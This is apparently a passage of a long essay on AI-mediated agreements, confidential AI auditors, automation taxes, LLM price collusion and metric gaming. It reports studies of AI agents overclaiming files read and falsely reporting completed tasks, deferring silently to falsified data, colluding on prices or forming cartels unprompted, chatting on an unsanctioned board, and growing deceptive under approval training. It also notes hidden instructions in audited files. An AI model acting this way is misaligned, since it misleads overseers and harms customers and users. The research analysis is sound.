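Current agents don't take full advantage of this protection. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten models over 2,000 runs, asking them to describe an invention to a possible buyer and scoring how much they disclosed from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told they had no enclave and 0.45 when told they had one, though no real enclave was used. Adding a security check that passed raised the average only to 0.47, and three of the ten models disclosed less after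 the check than before it. A failed check cut the average to 0.09. The agents therefore reacted strongly to a warning, but an unsupported claim of safety raised disclosure more than proof did. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents that were offered this kind of confidentiality formed fewer and weaker alliances.

The members of a pact also need to remember some things. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, shopkeepers who jointly forget a gang's past killings make its threats useless, because the gang can no longer build a reputation for ruthlessness. Similarly, if the seven firms forgot who had cheated, they could no longer threaten to retaliate. The auditor should therefore keep its verdict when it deletes the payroll files.

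### How accurate the auditors are

Researchers dispute how reliable AI monitors are, particularly when someone is trying to fool them. The results so far depend heavily on the question.

Rowstron tested his auditor on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. He asked it whether each codebase implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the auditor correctly answered "no" to both questions every time. With the right papers, five of its 42 answers were unexpected, and they seemed correct when a person looked into them. The auditor also found that Rowstron had not yet programmed the limits on questions described in a draft of his own paper.

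The auditor did worse on questions of judgement, such as whether the code was complete or of production quality. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, since the code was the same, yet 18 of 63 changed. A second AI with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the auditor's original 105 answers, all on questions of judgement. In one case, the auditor had called a codebase complete when, according to the second AI, its source files were empty shells. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

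False alarms can be far more common than the 5% in the earlier calculation. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers checked an AI judge's rulings on whether other AI agents had followed four written policies. The two researchers agreed on 207 of 208 cases. Among those 207, they found violations in 20% and the judge found them in 77%, with 121 false alarms and 4 misses. These figures imply that the judge caught about 90% of violations but flagged 73% of compliant cases. If the seven firms used this judge to decide when to end their pact, its false alarms would make cooperation impossible at δ = 0.9. It might still be useful for choosing which records a human auditor should read.

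An AI auditor may also skip files and claim to have read them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to review 240 files of mathematical proofs. The model reported reading them all in full, but it had opened only one and missed all three planted errors. In another case, an agent that claimed to have read every record had left 413 files unopened, including the two that held the defects it missed. Ordinary software can catch this by counting the files an auditor opens, and Rowstron's log already records each file opened.

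Independent checks of this kind appear to greatly reduce false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported finishing a task when the underlying data showed otherwise. In one set of tests, the rate of false reports was 3% when a separate process could verify the agent's actions, and 44–52% when none could. AI judges were poor at spotting the false reports because they took an agent's confident wording as evidence that it had finished. If a firm's own AI writes its compliance reports, an auditor should check the payroll system rather than rely on those reports.

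### Doctored records

A fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed since the audit began, but not that its contents were accurate. A firm could invent 200 employees before the audit, or leave out the division where it did most of its automating, and every file would still match its fingerprint.

AI reviewers seem to accept the records they are given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models checked answers that cited clauses in documents. When a register wrongly listed a current clause as replaced, one model rejected all nine correct answers that cited it or similar clauses, compared with six of nine without a register. Another model's rejections rose from four to eight. The samples are tiny, but the increase is a concern for any auditor that relies on a firm's own files.

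The auditor's log may not show that anything was wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave AI agents false findings about scans they had already assessed. When agents went along with a false finding, they almost never mentioned that it conflicted with their earlier assessment. They mentioned the conflict in 2 of 13 cases in one of the study's eleven groups, and in no cases in the other ten. Many described visual details that contradicted what they had written minutes earlier.

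A firm could also hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to ignore any breach. Rowstron concedes that he can't prevent this, since the auditor has to read the files. He argues that the firm would have to plant the instructions before the audit and sign a log that includes them, which leaves evidence for a court. The other firms can also use one of their questions to ask whether the files contain such instructions. But they can't see the log unless the audited firm or a court releases it, so the evidence deters cheating only if someone becomes suspicious enough to demand it.

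A firm can doctor its own records more easily than records held by outsiders. If it invented two hundred employees, it would also need tax payments and bank transfers for them, and the supplier of a large AI system would have its own invoices. A pact could require the auditor to compare these outside records with the firm's files. The firm might still collude with its supplier, but it would have to bring more people into the fraud.

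### Trusting whoever built the auditor

Even if the seven firms agree on an AI auditor, they might still wonder whether its maker favours one of them. Remote attestation can confirm which program is running, but not that the AI model is fair or free of hidden backdoors. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model could serve as a trusted third party, but assumes that someone has vetted the model first. The paper also acknowledges that the model's guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs.

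An open model, which anyone can download and inspect, would be easier to vet. But a firm could then run its own copy and adjust its falsified records until they passed. Keeping the model secret prevents this, though the firms then have to trust its maker.

Rowstron ran his tests with Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Google's servers, so the audited data went to Google, even though the other side never saw it. He could have run a smaller open model entirely inside the enclave, though with less accuracy. His computer lacked the hardware for an enclave, so he simulated one. He expects frontier models to run in real enclaves soon, and Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which Nvidia's confidential-computing chips ran language models with a slowdown of at most 7%.

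Even then, the firms would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as Duddu and He assume they do. Researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring how long computations take or which parts of memory they use. An auditor could hide some of this information by always taking the same time to reply, which Rowstron suggested but did not implement.

Using several auditors from different makers would reduce the need to trust any one of them. Suppose each of three auditors catches 70% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of honest firms, and the pact's members act only when at least two auditors accuse the same firm. If the auditors' errors are independent, together they catch 78% of cheats and wrongly accuse 0.7% of honest firms. But models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, and the same forged payroll could fool all three.

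### Keeping to the letter

A firm can pass an honest audit of accurate records and still defeat the purpose of the pact. Suppose the pact lets a firm with 1,000 positions replace at most 350 workers with AI. The firm replaces 350, then dismisses 300 more and sends their work to a contractor that does it with AI. If the auditor is asked whether the firm has replaced more than 350 workers with its own AI systems, the truthful answer is no. But 650 people have lost their jobs, and the other firms lose the sales that the pact was meant to protect.

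Rowstron noticed that his auditor's answers could be very literal. Asked whether some code would compile, it answered that the programming language doesn't need compiling. He concluded that people have to word their questions carefully. The seven firms could ask more broadly whether a firm had "avoided the intent of the pact", but that question calls for judgement, and his auditor often changed its answer on such questions.

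## Designing institutions and protecting outsiders

If the pact doesn't cover contractors, an auditor who notices after everyone has signed can do little about it. The seven firms would do better to find the gap while drafting. Several researchers think AI can help people write rules as well as make deals.

### Finding the loopholes first

Forethought calls tools that predict how people will behave under a set of rules "charter tech." Given a treaty, a voting procedure or a company's charter, such a tool would work out what each party gains by following or bending the rules, forecast the behavior they would settle into, look for ways to abuse the rules, and suggest safer wording. For the automation pact, it might identify that a firm could evade the limit by hiring a contractor, moving work to a subsidiary, or selling a department to a friendly owner who automates it and sells the work back.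 The firms could close all three loopholes by limiting the fall in what they and their suppliers pay human workers, instead of counting positions.

Tax law is a good test for these tools because well-paid advisers already search it for gaps. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a loophole in an advanced tax-planning case. With enough computing power, public bodies or campaigners could test every new law this way. The prototype's bottleneck was translating legal language into formal rules, which even large models did poorly.

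*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) uses a language model to help turn a statute into formal rules and an ordinary logic program to check those rules for contradictions. On its own, GPT-4o struggled to find a known inconsistency in the US tax code without expert guidance. GPT-4o was old by late 2026, so this result is weak evidence about newer models.

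Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, report that a model devised an apparently novel tax strategy. They hope tax agencies will use this ability against tax abuse, but a rich taxpayer's adviser could run the same search. Who benefits depends largely on timing. A legislature that searches a bill for loopholes before passing it can fix the wording. Once the bill is law, an adviser can use a loophole the day they find it, while the legislature may need a year to close it.

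Drafters can also try out rules on simulated people. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models play the members of a society and run its legislature, courts and enforcement. At set intervals, the legislature collects the disputes members have brought, especially those no existing law covered, and adds, changes or removes rules. If a simulated firm hired a contractor to get around the pact, the court would find that no rule forbade it, and the legislature could then add a rule against it.

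An experiment in *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing the rules of interaction could change a group of AI agents' outcomes, even when their preferences, payoffs and identities stayed the same. These rules include who moves first, who can talk to whom and who can leave. This makes simulation an easy way to compare rules. But the builder must choose a turn order and how agents share information, and the result may depend on those choices instead of the policy being tested. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, adds that the outputs vary from run to run and are hard to validate.

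Simulations are more trustworthy for finding loopholes than for forecasting how many firms will use them. If a simulated firm gets around a pact by hiring a contractor, anyone can read the pact and confirm that it doesn't mention contractors, even if the simulated firm behaved unrealistically. But nobody can check a prediction that 30% of firms will hire contractors until real firms have responded to the pact.

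### Deliberation with an AI mediator

People who will live under a rule often disagree about what it should achieve. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Each participant writes an opinion. One language model drafts possible statements, and a second predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one. The participants then criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

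*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the experiment in April and May 2023 and rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and fairer than those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a modest majority of more than 56% preferred the AI's statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided after the discussions and that approval of the statements rose after participants criticised them.

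The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give minority opinions extra weight. This may protect people who would otherwise lose every vote, but a small, organised group that knew about it might write critiques just to pull the statement its way.

One critic, Volpe, objects to the goal of consensus. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think that deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most acceptable statement may work against people's freedom to argue. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also reviews a study in which some groups were much less willing than others to accept the idea of AI-assisted deliberation. If those groups don't take part, a statement that every participant accepts may not represent the public.

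A mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A nurse on night shifts could take part in a debate she has no time to attend, but she might miss the arguments that would have changed her mind. The Habermas Machine's groups became less divided partly because people changed their beliefs, and the nurse's beliefs would not change just because her representative changed its position.

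Neither system helps people who aren't invited to take part. The seven owners could deliberate flawlessly about their pact without hearing from any workers or customers.

### A tax instead of a pact

Governments can impose rules on people who never agreed to them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies for the automation race. In their model, only a tax on each automated position reduces automation all the way to the rate that would be best for owners if every firm adopted it.

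The other remedies fall short for different reasons. A universal basic income raises spending whether or not firms automate, so it doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits takes the same share of whatever the firm earns, so the firm's best choice doesn't change. Retraining helps because laid-off workers who find good jobs keep spending. Giving workers a share of profits also helps, but only a little. In the example with seven firms, even giving workers all the profits would narrow the gap between the two automation rates only from 0.30 to 0.26.

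The right tax on an automated position equals the sales it costs the firm's six rivals, a harm the firm otherwise ignores. That loss is 0.30 of a yearly wage, so the tax is $15,000 per position if the wage is $50,000. With this tax, each firm voluntarily stops automating at the best common rate.

The tax office can demand payroll records and inspect purchases of AI systems, whereas a rival can only ask for this information. The tax rate doesn't have to be exact, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the right amount. A tax of 0.15, half the right amount, would remove three quarters of the loss.

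Whether the owners would support the tax depends on what the government does with the money. A firm with 1,000 positions would automate 350 of them and pay $5.25 million a year in tax. If the government kept the money, the firm would be $3 million worse off than it was in the race. If the government gave each firm a fixed $5.25 million back, regardless of how much it automated, the firm would be $2.25 million better off. The government could instead spend the money on retraining. If workers then recovered 70% of their lost pay instead of 30%, the right tax would fall to about $6,400 a position.

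Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each remedy by this one gap and acknowledge leaving out administrative costs and politics. Their result also requires a government that knows roughly how much each layoff costs the industry and wants to set the tax accordingly. A firm might move to a country without the tax, and governments might then race to the bottom themselves to attract such firms.

The tax is also set to produce the automation rate that is best for the owners. If a dollar of workers' income counted half as much as a dollar of profit, the best rate in this example would be zero. Owners negotiating among themselves would have no reason to discuss how much workers' income should count.

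### The regulator's own incentives

Krier wants the state to define rights and enforce contracts but not to manage details, partly because special interests learn to exploit the system. The automation tax illustrates the problem. If the government kept the revenue, the seven firms would together lose $21 million a year compared with the race, so they would spend up to that much to stop the tax. Workers would gain about $73.5 million in pay, but none could know whether their job would be among the 2,100 saved, so few would have a strong reason to campaign for the tax.

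AI could help on both sides of this problem. Workers' delegates could find one another and pay for a campaign together. A regulator could use AI to match payrolls against contractors' invoices, or to test a firm's pricing software in a simulated market before the firm uses it. Krier expects agents to give officials quick feedback on how a policy is affecting people. He also wants automated systems to monitor public spending and look for signs that an industry has captured its regulator.

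But better tools don't give a regulator a reason to use them. An official who hopes for a job at one of the seven firms could limit the AI auditor to questions about positions, and it would never find the contractor.

An outside body could monitor the regulator using a tool Forethought proposes, which would check public bodies' statements against their internal records. Forethought gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A continuous review might have compared public assurances about Horizon with internal reports of faults.

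Even a good system of this kind would raise many false alarms. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 checkable statements a year and 100 of them are false. A system that catches 90% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would raise 585 flags, of which only 90 would be correct. People independent of the agency would still have to sort through them. Forethought suggests giving the accused body a chance to reply. It expects institutions to resist handing over more data, so it recommends starting with oversight bodies that already have access.

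### Cartels without a meeting

The tools that help people escape a prisoner's dilemma can also help them harm others. Sellers who fix prices, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers whose costs are 1.00 a unit. If each pursues its own profit, the price settles at 1.33 and each earns 0.08. If all four charge 2.05, the price a monopolist would set, each earns 0.20. If one of them then cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

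Lee's demand formula also implies that customers lose 0.66 when the price rises from 1.33 to 2.05, while the sellers together gain 0.48. If bargaining were free, the customers could pay the sellers 0.50 to keep the price at 1.33, and both sides would be better off than under the cartel. But then any group of sellers could make money by threatening to form a cartel. A law against cartels spares customers that payment. So even if bargaining were free, a state would still have to decide who holds which rights and defend them.

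Cartels usually struggle because their members cheat. They also have to agree on a price and detect secret discounts without leaving evidence. A mediator, a bond and a confidential auditor could solve these problems for a cartel, as they could for the wage pact.

Language models may raise prices without any of these tools. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate. They were given past prices and told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding. The experiment was run 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. One set brought profits close to a monopolist's, while prices were lower with the other, which noted that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents seemed to reward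 high prices and punish low ones in later rounds, much as firms do in repeated games.

Later experiments tested how far this result depends on the sellers being alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told some to care about long-run profit ("patient") and others to care only about the present ("short-sighted").

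| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Five sellers almost restored competition here, which makes collusion look fragile, but Lee got high prices from four sellers. In 20 runs of 200 rounds each, markets in which every seller used Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The figure was 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and zero with GPT, whose prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might behave differently.

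Mixing models from different companies did not reliably help customers. In Lee's experiment, markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from how each model behaved in single-model markets, because Gemini opened at a high price and others followed. Only a market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced slightly below it. A regulator that fined whoever raised the price first would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

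The way a firm sets up its pricing agent can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, a market where most standard pricing algorithms end up competing. Language-model agents could keep prices high when they saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. They moved towards competition when they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plans only periodically. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need to examine these choices as well as the model and its instructions.

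In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although nobody had told them to collude. Agents may also communicate without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that monitoring their stated reasoning could not by itself protect against collusion. Forbidding collusion may not work either. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but an instruction not to collude did not. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that agents did respond to such instructions, so the wording or the model may matter. It is safer to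 base enforcement on measured prices than on instructions or the agents' explanations.

All these results come from simulated markets, but Lee also cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

Large platforms may also be able to exploit customers without any agreement with sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which leads the agents to make bad purchases for their customers.

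### Do open tools favour defence?

These tools could help cartels and coups, but Forethought argues that people will probably build them anyway, so careful developers should get involved early and steer the designs towards defence. It considers open facilitation and widely available charter analysis fairly safe, and secret coordination much riskier. It notes that small cliques can already organise more easily than the public, so easier coordination might help large groups catch up.

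That last point has some merit, because a million citizens can't meet to make a plan the way a dozen conspirators can. With conditional commitments, each citizen could promise to strike against a coup on the condition that 100,000 others did too, so nobody would have to go first. But officers planning the coup could also secretly commit to act only if enough others did. They would need fewer people and could choose when to act, so citizens would benefit only if they had made their commitments beforehand.

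Openness can help a cartel. Krier's scheme relies on agents that publish prices, which makes bribes and unfair offers easier to spot. But the agents in Bichler and colleagues' experiment kept prices high when they could see what rivals had charged. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, restricting one agent's access to market data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%. They connect this result to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, because that case targeted information sharing among competitors. Customers need current prices to compare offers, but sellers can publish these without giving each other a detailed record of past prices.

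Wide access to charter analysis has a similar weakness. If everyone can search a company's rules for a way to seize control, shareholders can find the flaws too, but they must be able to amend the rules quickly to fix them in time. Drafters should run the search before the rules take effect, and might publish the results only after fixing what they find. For old laws that take years to amend, a public search may help attackers more than defenders.

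Forethought expects some of these tools to need a lot of computing power, and warns that rich users may benefit first while large public groups lag behind. Giving everyone the same program would not help much if a dominant firm could run it a thousand times as often as its customers could.

Confidential monitoring is the hardest case, because the same secrecy that protects a legitimate pact also protects a cartel. An enclave that hides payroll files for the wage pact could also hide a cartel's reports of who had given customers a secret discount. One possible safeguard is to require auditors to keep encrypted logs that a court could open. Criminals would avoid auditors that kept such logs, so the rule would work mainly against firms that needed a lawful service.

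### AI and central control

Krier rejects the view that AI is as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction and that a central authority should therefore control it. He argues that AI can also strengthen the institutions that keep people safe, which may make central control unnecessary. But he accepts that the state must forbid catastrophic uses of AI, and a state that can detect a secret pathogen laboratory would have tools for watching other people too.

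AI could also weaken the argument, made by economists since Friedrich Hayek, that central planners cannot know what millions of people want or what conditions are like in each place. Krier relies on this argument when he prefers bargaining to regulation. But an AI delegate that can report to a truck operator how much compensation a family would accept for diesel fumes could also report it to a ministry.

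A ministry would have an advantage over a private mediator. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem limits what bargaining can achieve when people can walk away and the mediator has to balance its books. A government can make everyone take part and cover any shortfall from taxes. But people who expect a ministry to use their answers against them have a reason to lie to it, or to tell their delegates less.

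AI might also free rulers from a restraint that Alexander describes, the need to keep generals and officials loyal. A ruler whose AI systems did the officials' work would have fewer people to please. Krier's automated audits might reveal abuses, but someone would still need the power to stop them.

Krier expects power to stay dispersed because running a very general model for every small task is expensive, so firms would offer many specialised agents instead. He also argues that a failure in one of millions of delegates would be less dangerous than a failure in a single central system. But he accepts that many delegates may come from the same few models. If so, one flaw could affect millions of them at once, and customers who switched brands might get the same flaw.

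Power could also become concentrated without any government planning it. A reader commenting on Forethought's proposals argued that power will collect around whoever runs the systems people use to reach agreements. A company that mediated most wage talks could favour employers by a few cents an hour in every deal. The employees in Anthropic's trading experiment mostly did not notice that weaker agents got them worse prices, and a small bias that affected everyone would be harder to notice because nobody would have a better deal to compare with their own.

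## What agreements count and what they leave out

Suppose the owners of all seven firms sign the agreement, a bond makes it binding, and an honest auditor checks compliance. Each firm then automates 35% of its positions instead of 65%, and every owner earns more. But an agreement improves the outcomes its terms cover, as judged by the people who sign it, and these owners considered only profit. They cared about workers' pay because workers spend part of it on the firms' products.

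### The workers who didn't sign

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a planner who cares about workers' income as well as profits, and who maximises

S = μ × (workers' income) + (1 − μ) × (owners' profits)

Here μ is the weight on workers, from 0 to 1. The planner's best automation rate is

α = (s − ℓ)/k − μℓ/[λ(1 − μ)k]

The first term is the automation rate that is best for the owners, 0.35. The second is how much further the planner would reduce automation to protect pay. If μ is 0.25, a dollar of pay counts a third as much as a dollar of profit. The second term is then 0.23, and the planner chooses a rate of about 0.12.

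By this standard, the pact allows three times too much automation, yet it still does most of the good that the planner could do. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best rate. The race ends 0.53 above that rate and the pact 0.23 above it, so the pact removes about 81% of the loss. The share is smaller for planners who care more about workers:

| Value of $1 of pay, compared with $1 of profit | Best rate | Share of the race's loss that the pact removes |
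|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.35 | 100% |
| one third | 0.12 | 81% |
| one half | 0 | 71% |
| the same | 0 | 58% |
| only pay counts | 0 | 46% |

For the firms with 1,000 positions each, the pact is worth $10.5 million a year to each firm's workers and $2.25 million to its owner. Workers gain the most, although nobody consulted them about the pact. Layoffs hurt rival firms' sales as well as workers, so when owners limit layoffs to protect one another's sales, they also preserve jobs.

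The owners have no reason to cut automation below 35%. Cutting it to zero would raise pay by another $12.25 million per firm but cost each owner about $3.1 million. Workers could pay the owners to do it, but workers in this example spend half their income on the firms' products, so each dollar they hand over costs the firms 50 cents in sales. An owner therefore breaks even at a payment of about $6.1 million rather than $3.1 million. At $8 million, the owner gains about $0.9 million and the firm's workers gain $4.25 million.

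Krier's coalitions of delegates could make such an offer, though each worker would be tempted to let the others pay. Workers' delegates could also bargain with each employer separately for severance pay. If severance replaced a fifth of the lost wage, the racing firms would stop at 46% instead of 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that these separate deals still leave out the harm each firm does to its rivals.

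### Two platforms and their viewers

The automation pact happened to benefit the workers, but other pacts with the same structure hurt the people outside them. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 2005) models two channels that earn money only from adverts, which viewers dislike and may switch channels to avoid. The following example applies this model to two free video platforms.

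When advertising is very scarce, advertisers pay 2.4 cents per viewer for a minute of it, and the price falls by 0.1 cents with each minute that a platform shows per hour. At 6 minutes an hour, a platform earns 10.8 cents per viewer. At 12 minutes it earns 14.4 cents, the most it can get. But it loses one eighteenth of all viewers to its rival for each minute of adverts it shows above the rival's total. When the two platforms compete, both settle at 6 minutes.

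The table shows what each platform earns, in cents per viewer in the whole market, with A's figure first.

| | B shows 6 minutes | B shows 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows 6 minutes** | 5.4, 5.4 | 9.0, 2.4 |
| **A shows 12 minutes** | 2.4, 9.0 | 7.2, 7.2 |

The platforms face the same dilemma as the shirt makers, and a mediator, a bond and an auditor could get both platforms to 12 minutes.

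Suppose each minute of adverts annoys a viewer as much as losing 1.8 cents. Under the pact, each viewer loses the equivalent of 10.8 cents an hour. The platforms together gain 3.6 cents per viewer, and advertisers gain 5.4 cents because they get more airtime at a lower price. Overall, the three groups together lose 1.8 cents per viewer.

If viewers minded adverts only a third as much and were only a third as attached to their favourite platform, they would switch exactly as before, so the platforms' table would be the same. But viewers would lose only 3.6 cents from the pact, and everyone together would gain 5.4 cents. So nobody could tell from the table alone whether the pact was good for society. Anderson and Coate likewise find that competing channels may show too much advertising or too little, and that a monopoly can produce a better result.

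American broadcasters once agreed, through the National Association of Broadcasters, to cap the number of commercial minutes per hour. The agreement lasted until a 1981 ruling held that it violated antitrust law. Such a cap can be profitable when channels compete mainly for advertisers, because scarcer airtime sells for more. Viewers who disliked adverts would also have been better off with the cap.

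### When coordinating on a proxy helps

A pact makes its members take account of the harm they do to one another, so it discourages moves that hurt rivals. Outsiders tend to gain if those moves also hurt them, as layoffs do, and tend to lose if the moves help them. For example, viewers benefit when a platform shows fewer adverts to draw them from a rival, and buyers benefit when a seller undercuts a cartel.

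The same condition applies when competitors coordinate on a proxy. Coordination helps if the race damages both the proxy and the thing people value, but it harms if competition kept the two aligned. The platforms pursued advertising revenue, which tracked viewers' enjoyment only because annoyed viewers could leave for the other platform. Once both platforms show 12 minutes of ads, switching doesn't help viewers. The pact has removed the need to please customers, which is one of the restraints on Alexander's list.

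The condition holds even when the harm from automation becomes a benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a case in which laid-off workers find jobs that pay 20% more. Each layoff then raises rivals' sales, and firms that ignore this benefit automate too little. The seven firms would choose an automation level of 0.71 on their own and 0.80 in a pact, and the extra automation would also raise workers' incomes.

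An agreement made for profit can also reduce a harm that the parties did not consider, as happened with oil. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, restricts output to raise prices. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) used data on the costs and capacity of nearly all the world's oil fields to estimate what a perfectly competitive market would have produced from 1970 to 2021. They found that market power kept more than 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, about as much as three years of oil use emits at current rates. They value the avoided damage at $4,073 billion, which is more than the economic loss from producing less oil and producing it from higher-cost fields.

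That figure assumes each tonne does $250 of damage, and a lower value would reduce it proportionally. The figure also includes the effects of taxes, subsidies and other distortions, because the comparison is with a perfect market. Asker and colleagues do not estimate how much buyers of oil lost to producers, and they don't recommend a cartel as climate policy.

OPEC was also a clumsy way to cut emissions. Its members held back oil that was cheap to extract and relatively clean, and producers elsewhere replaced part of it with dirtier oil. An agreement that counted carbon would have held back the dirtiest oil first.

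### Rewarding what an auditor can check

Even people who care about the right things can write only some of them into an enforceable agreement. Rowstron's AI auditor was reliable on facts but much less reliable on judgements, so a pact that relies on such an auditor will tend to count measurable things such as jobs, minutes or tonnes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that strongly rewarding the measurable part of someone's work can damage the rest of it.

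One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Let *a* be a teacher's effort on drilling for the test and *b* her effort on teaching pupils to think. The school can measure only *a*, and pays *r* for each unit of it. For each unit of *b* she gets goodwill from pupils and parents, which is worth 1 to her. Her cost of effort is

(a² + b²)/2 + ab/2

The last term means that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. She maximises ra + b minus this cost, which requires r = a + b/2 and 1 = b + a/2, so a = (4r − 2)/3 and b = (4 − 2r)/3.

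| Reward for drilling (r) | Drilling (a) | Teaching to think (b) | a + b, minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the reward from 1 to 2 triples the drilling and ends the teaching that nobody measured. A ministry that saw only test scores would think the change had worked. But even if drilling is worth as much as teaching pupils to think, the teacher's extra effort cancels out all the benefit. Some teachers skip the effort altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her geography pupils the answers to a state test.

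The result depends on the two tasks competing for her energy. If drilling made it easier to teach pupils to think, the last term in the cost would be negative, and doubling the reward would raise *b* from 2 to 2.67. So rewarding a crude measure can be safe when effort on the measured work also makes the unmeasured work easier.

When measured and unmeasured tasks compete for a worker's effort, it may be best not to reward the measured one at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that home improvement contracts rarely penalize lateness, although delays are common and can be miserable for the homeowner. A builder who faced such a penalty would have reason to skimp on attention to detail and helpful advice, which no contract can specify well. In their model, if the job is worthless without this care, a fixed fee works better than any bonus for punctuality. Penalties for lateness are common in commercial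 construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

AI could make a penalty for lateness almost free to write and enforce, but a contractor facing that penalty might finish a homeowner's kitchen on time by doing worse work. Similarly, the shirt makers could agree on wages and then cut spending on ventilation or training. High transaction costs now keep many crude measures out of contracts. If AI lowers the cost of enforcing agreements faster than it improves measurement, more people will work to targets that leave out much of what matters.

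### Competing for approval

An audience, like the school, can reward only what it notices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, each with their own biography, who commented on the messages and chose one. Under one training method, the model learned from the message the majority preferred. Under another, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the comments. El and Zou then had trained and untrained models compete on new material and used GPT-4o to check their messages for deception and other problems.

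"Moloch's Bargain" reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. In one case, a model said that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a model changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

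A reader's comment on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) mocked the "spurious precision" of these percentages, which do need some explanation. The gains are relative to an even contest, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of the time. Two of the three headline results also combine figures from different models or training methods. For example, the training that produced the 6.3% sales gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from the other method. The table pairs each model's results under text feedback with its own rate of deception.

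| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
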